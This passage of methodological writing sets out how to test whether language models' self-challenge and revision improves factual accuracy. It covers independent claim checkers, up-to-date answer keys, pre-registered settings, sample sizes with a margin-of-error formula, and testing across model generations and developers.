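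A separate checker should then split each draft and revision into claims and compare them with the source or with reliable references. Because models strongly favour their own output, the checker should not be the model that wrote and revised the text. People should also check a sample of its verdicts. The results need to include the number of supported claims, the share of claims that are supported, and a measure of how specific they are. Otherwise a revision could score well by becoming short or vague. Following each claim from draft to revision would also show how many errors the model fixed and how many true details it lost.

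One dataset is not enough to show that the gains hold. A reasonable set would include summaries with their sources, short questions that models answer from memory, and long factual answers. Some questions should have no findable answer, so that abstaining can be the right response. The answer keys must be up to date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular factuality benchmarks because researchers keep using old tests while the facts change. If a key is out of date, a revision that replaces an old fact with the current one is scored as breaking a correct answer.

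Researchers should choose the prompts, the number of rounds and any score threshold on separate examples, then leave them unchanged for the main test. They should also decide in advance what counts as success, because the choice of passing standard can change the conclusion, as researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School showed in a 2025 report that repeated each condition 100 times. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that scores on mathematics benchmarks are highly sensitive to random seeds, prompt format and the settings that control how a model picks tokens. An apparent effect of the challenge in a single run could therefore be due to this variation.

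The number of questions determines how small a gain the test can detect. If the challenge produces about as many fixes as breaks, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is roughly:

```
margin  =  1.96 · √(share of answers fixed or broken / number of questions)
```

If the challenge fixes or breaks 10% of the answers, the margin of error is about 4.4 points with 200 questions and 1.4 points with 2,000. Many of the gains reported for self-challenge are smaller than 4 points. Long texts need separate treatment because claims in the same text are not independent. For example, 20 biographies with 40 claims each provide much less evidence than 800 unrelated questions.

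The test should cover at least two generations of models from several developers. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations of four open model families on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. Scores changed between adjacent generations by well over the amount expected from chance, so a result for one generation may not apply to the next. Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that rankings of models that will soon be obsolete matter less than behaviour common to all of them. For self-challenge, a break rate that stayed high across developers and generations would be more informative than which model gained most.

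Dates matter because publication delays can make a study's models old by the time it appears. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, describes one that was accepted by journal editors only three days before publication, but whose newest model was already about 287 days old. Repeating an experiment later may also be impossible. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available to query when checked in August 2026. A test of self-challenge should therefore include some models whose weights anyone can download and keep. The researchers should also publish every draft, challenge and revision, so that others can recheck the claims after the models are no longer available.
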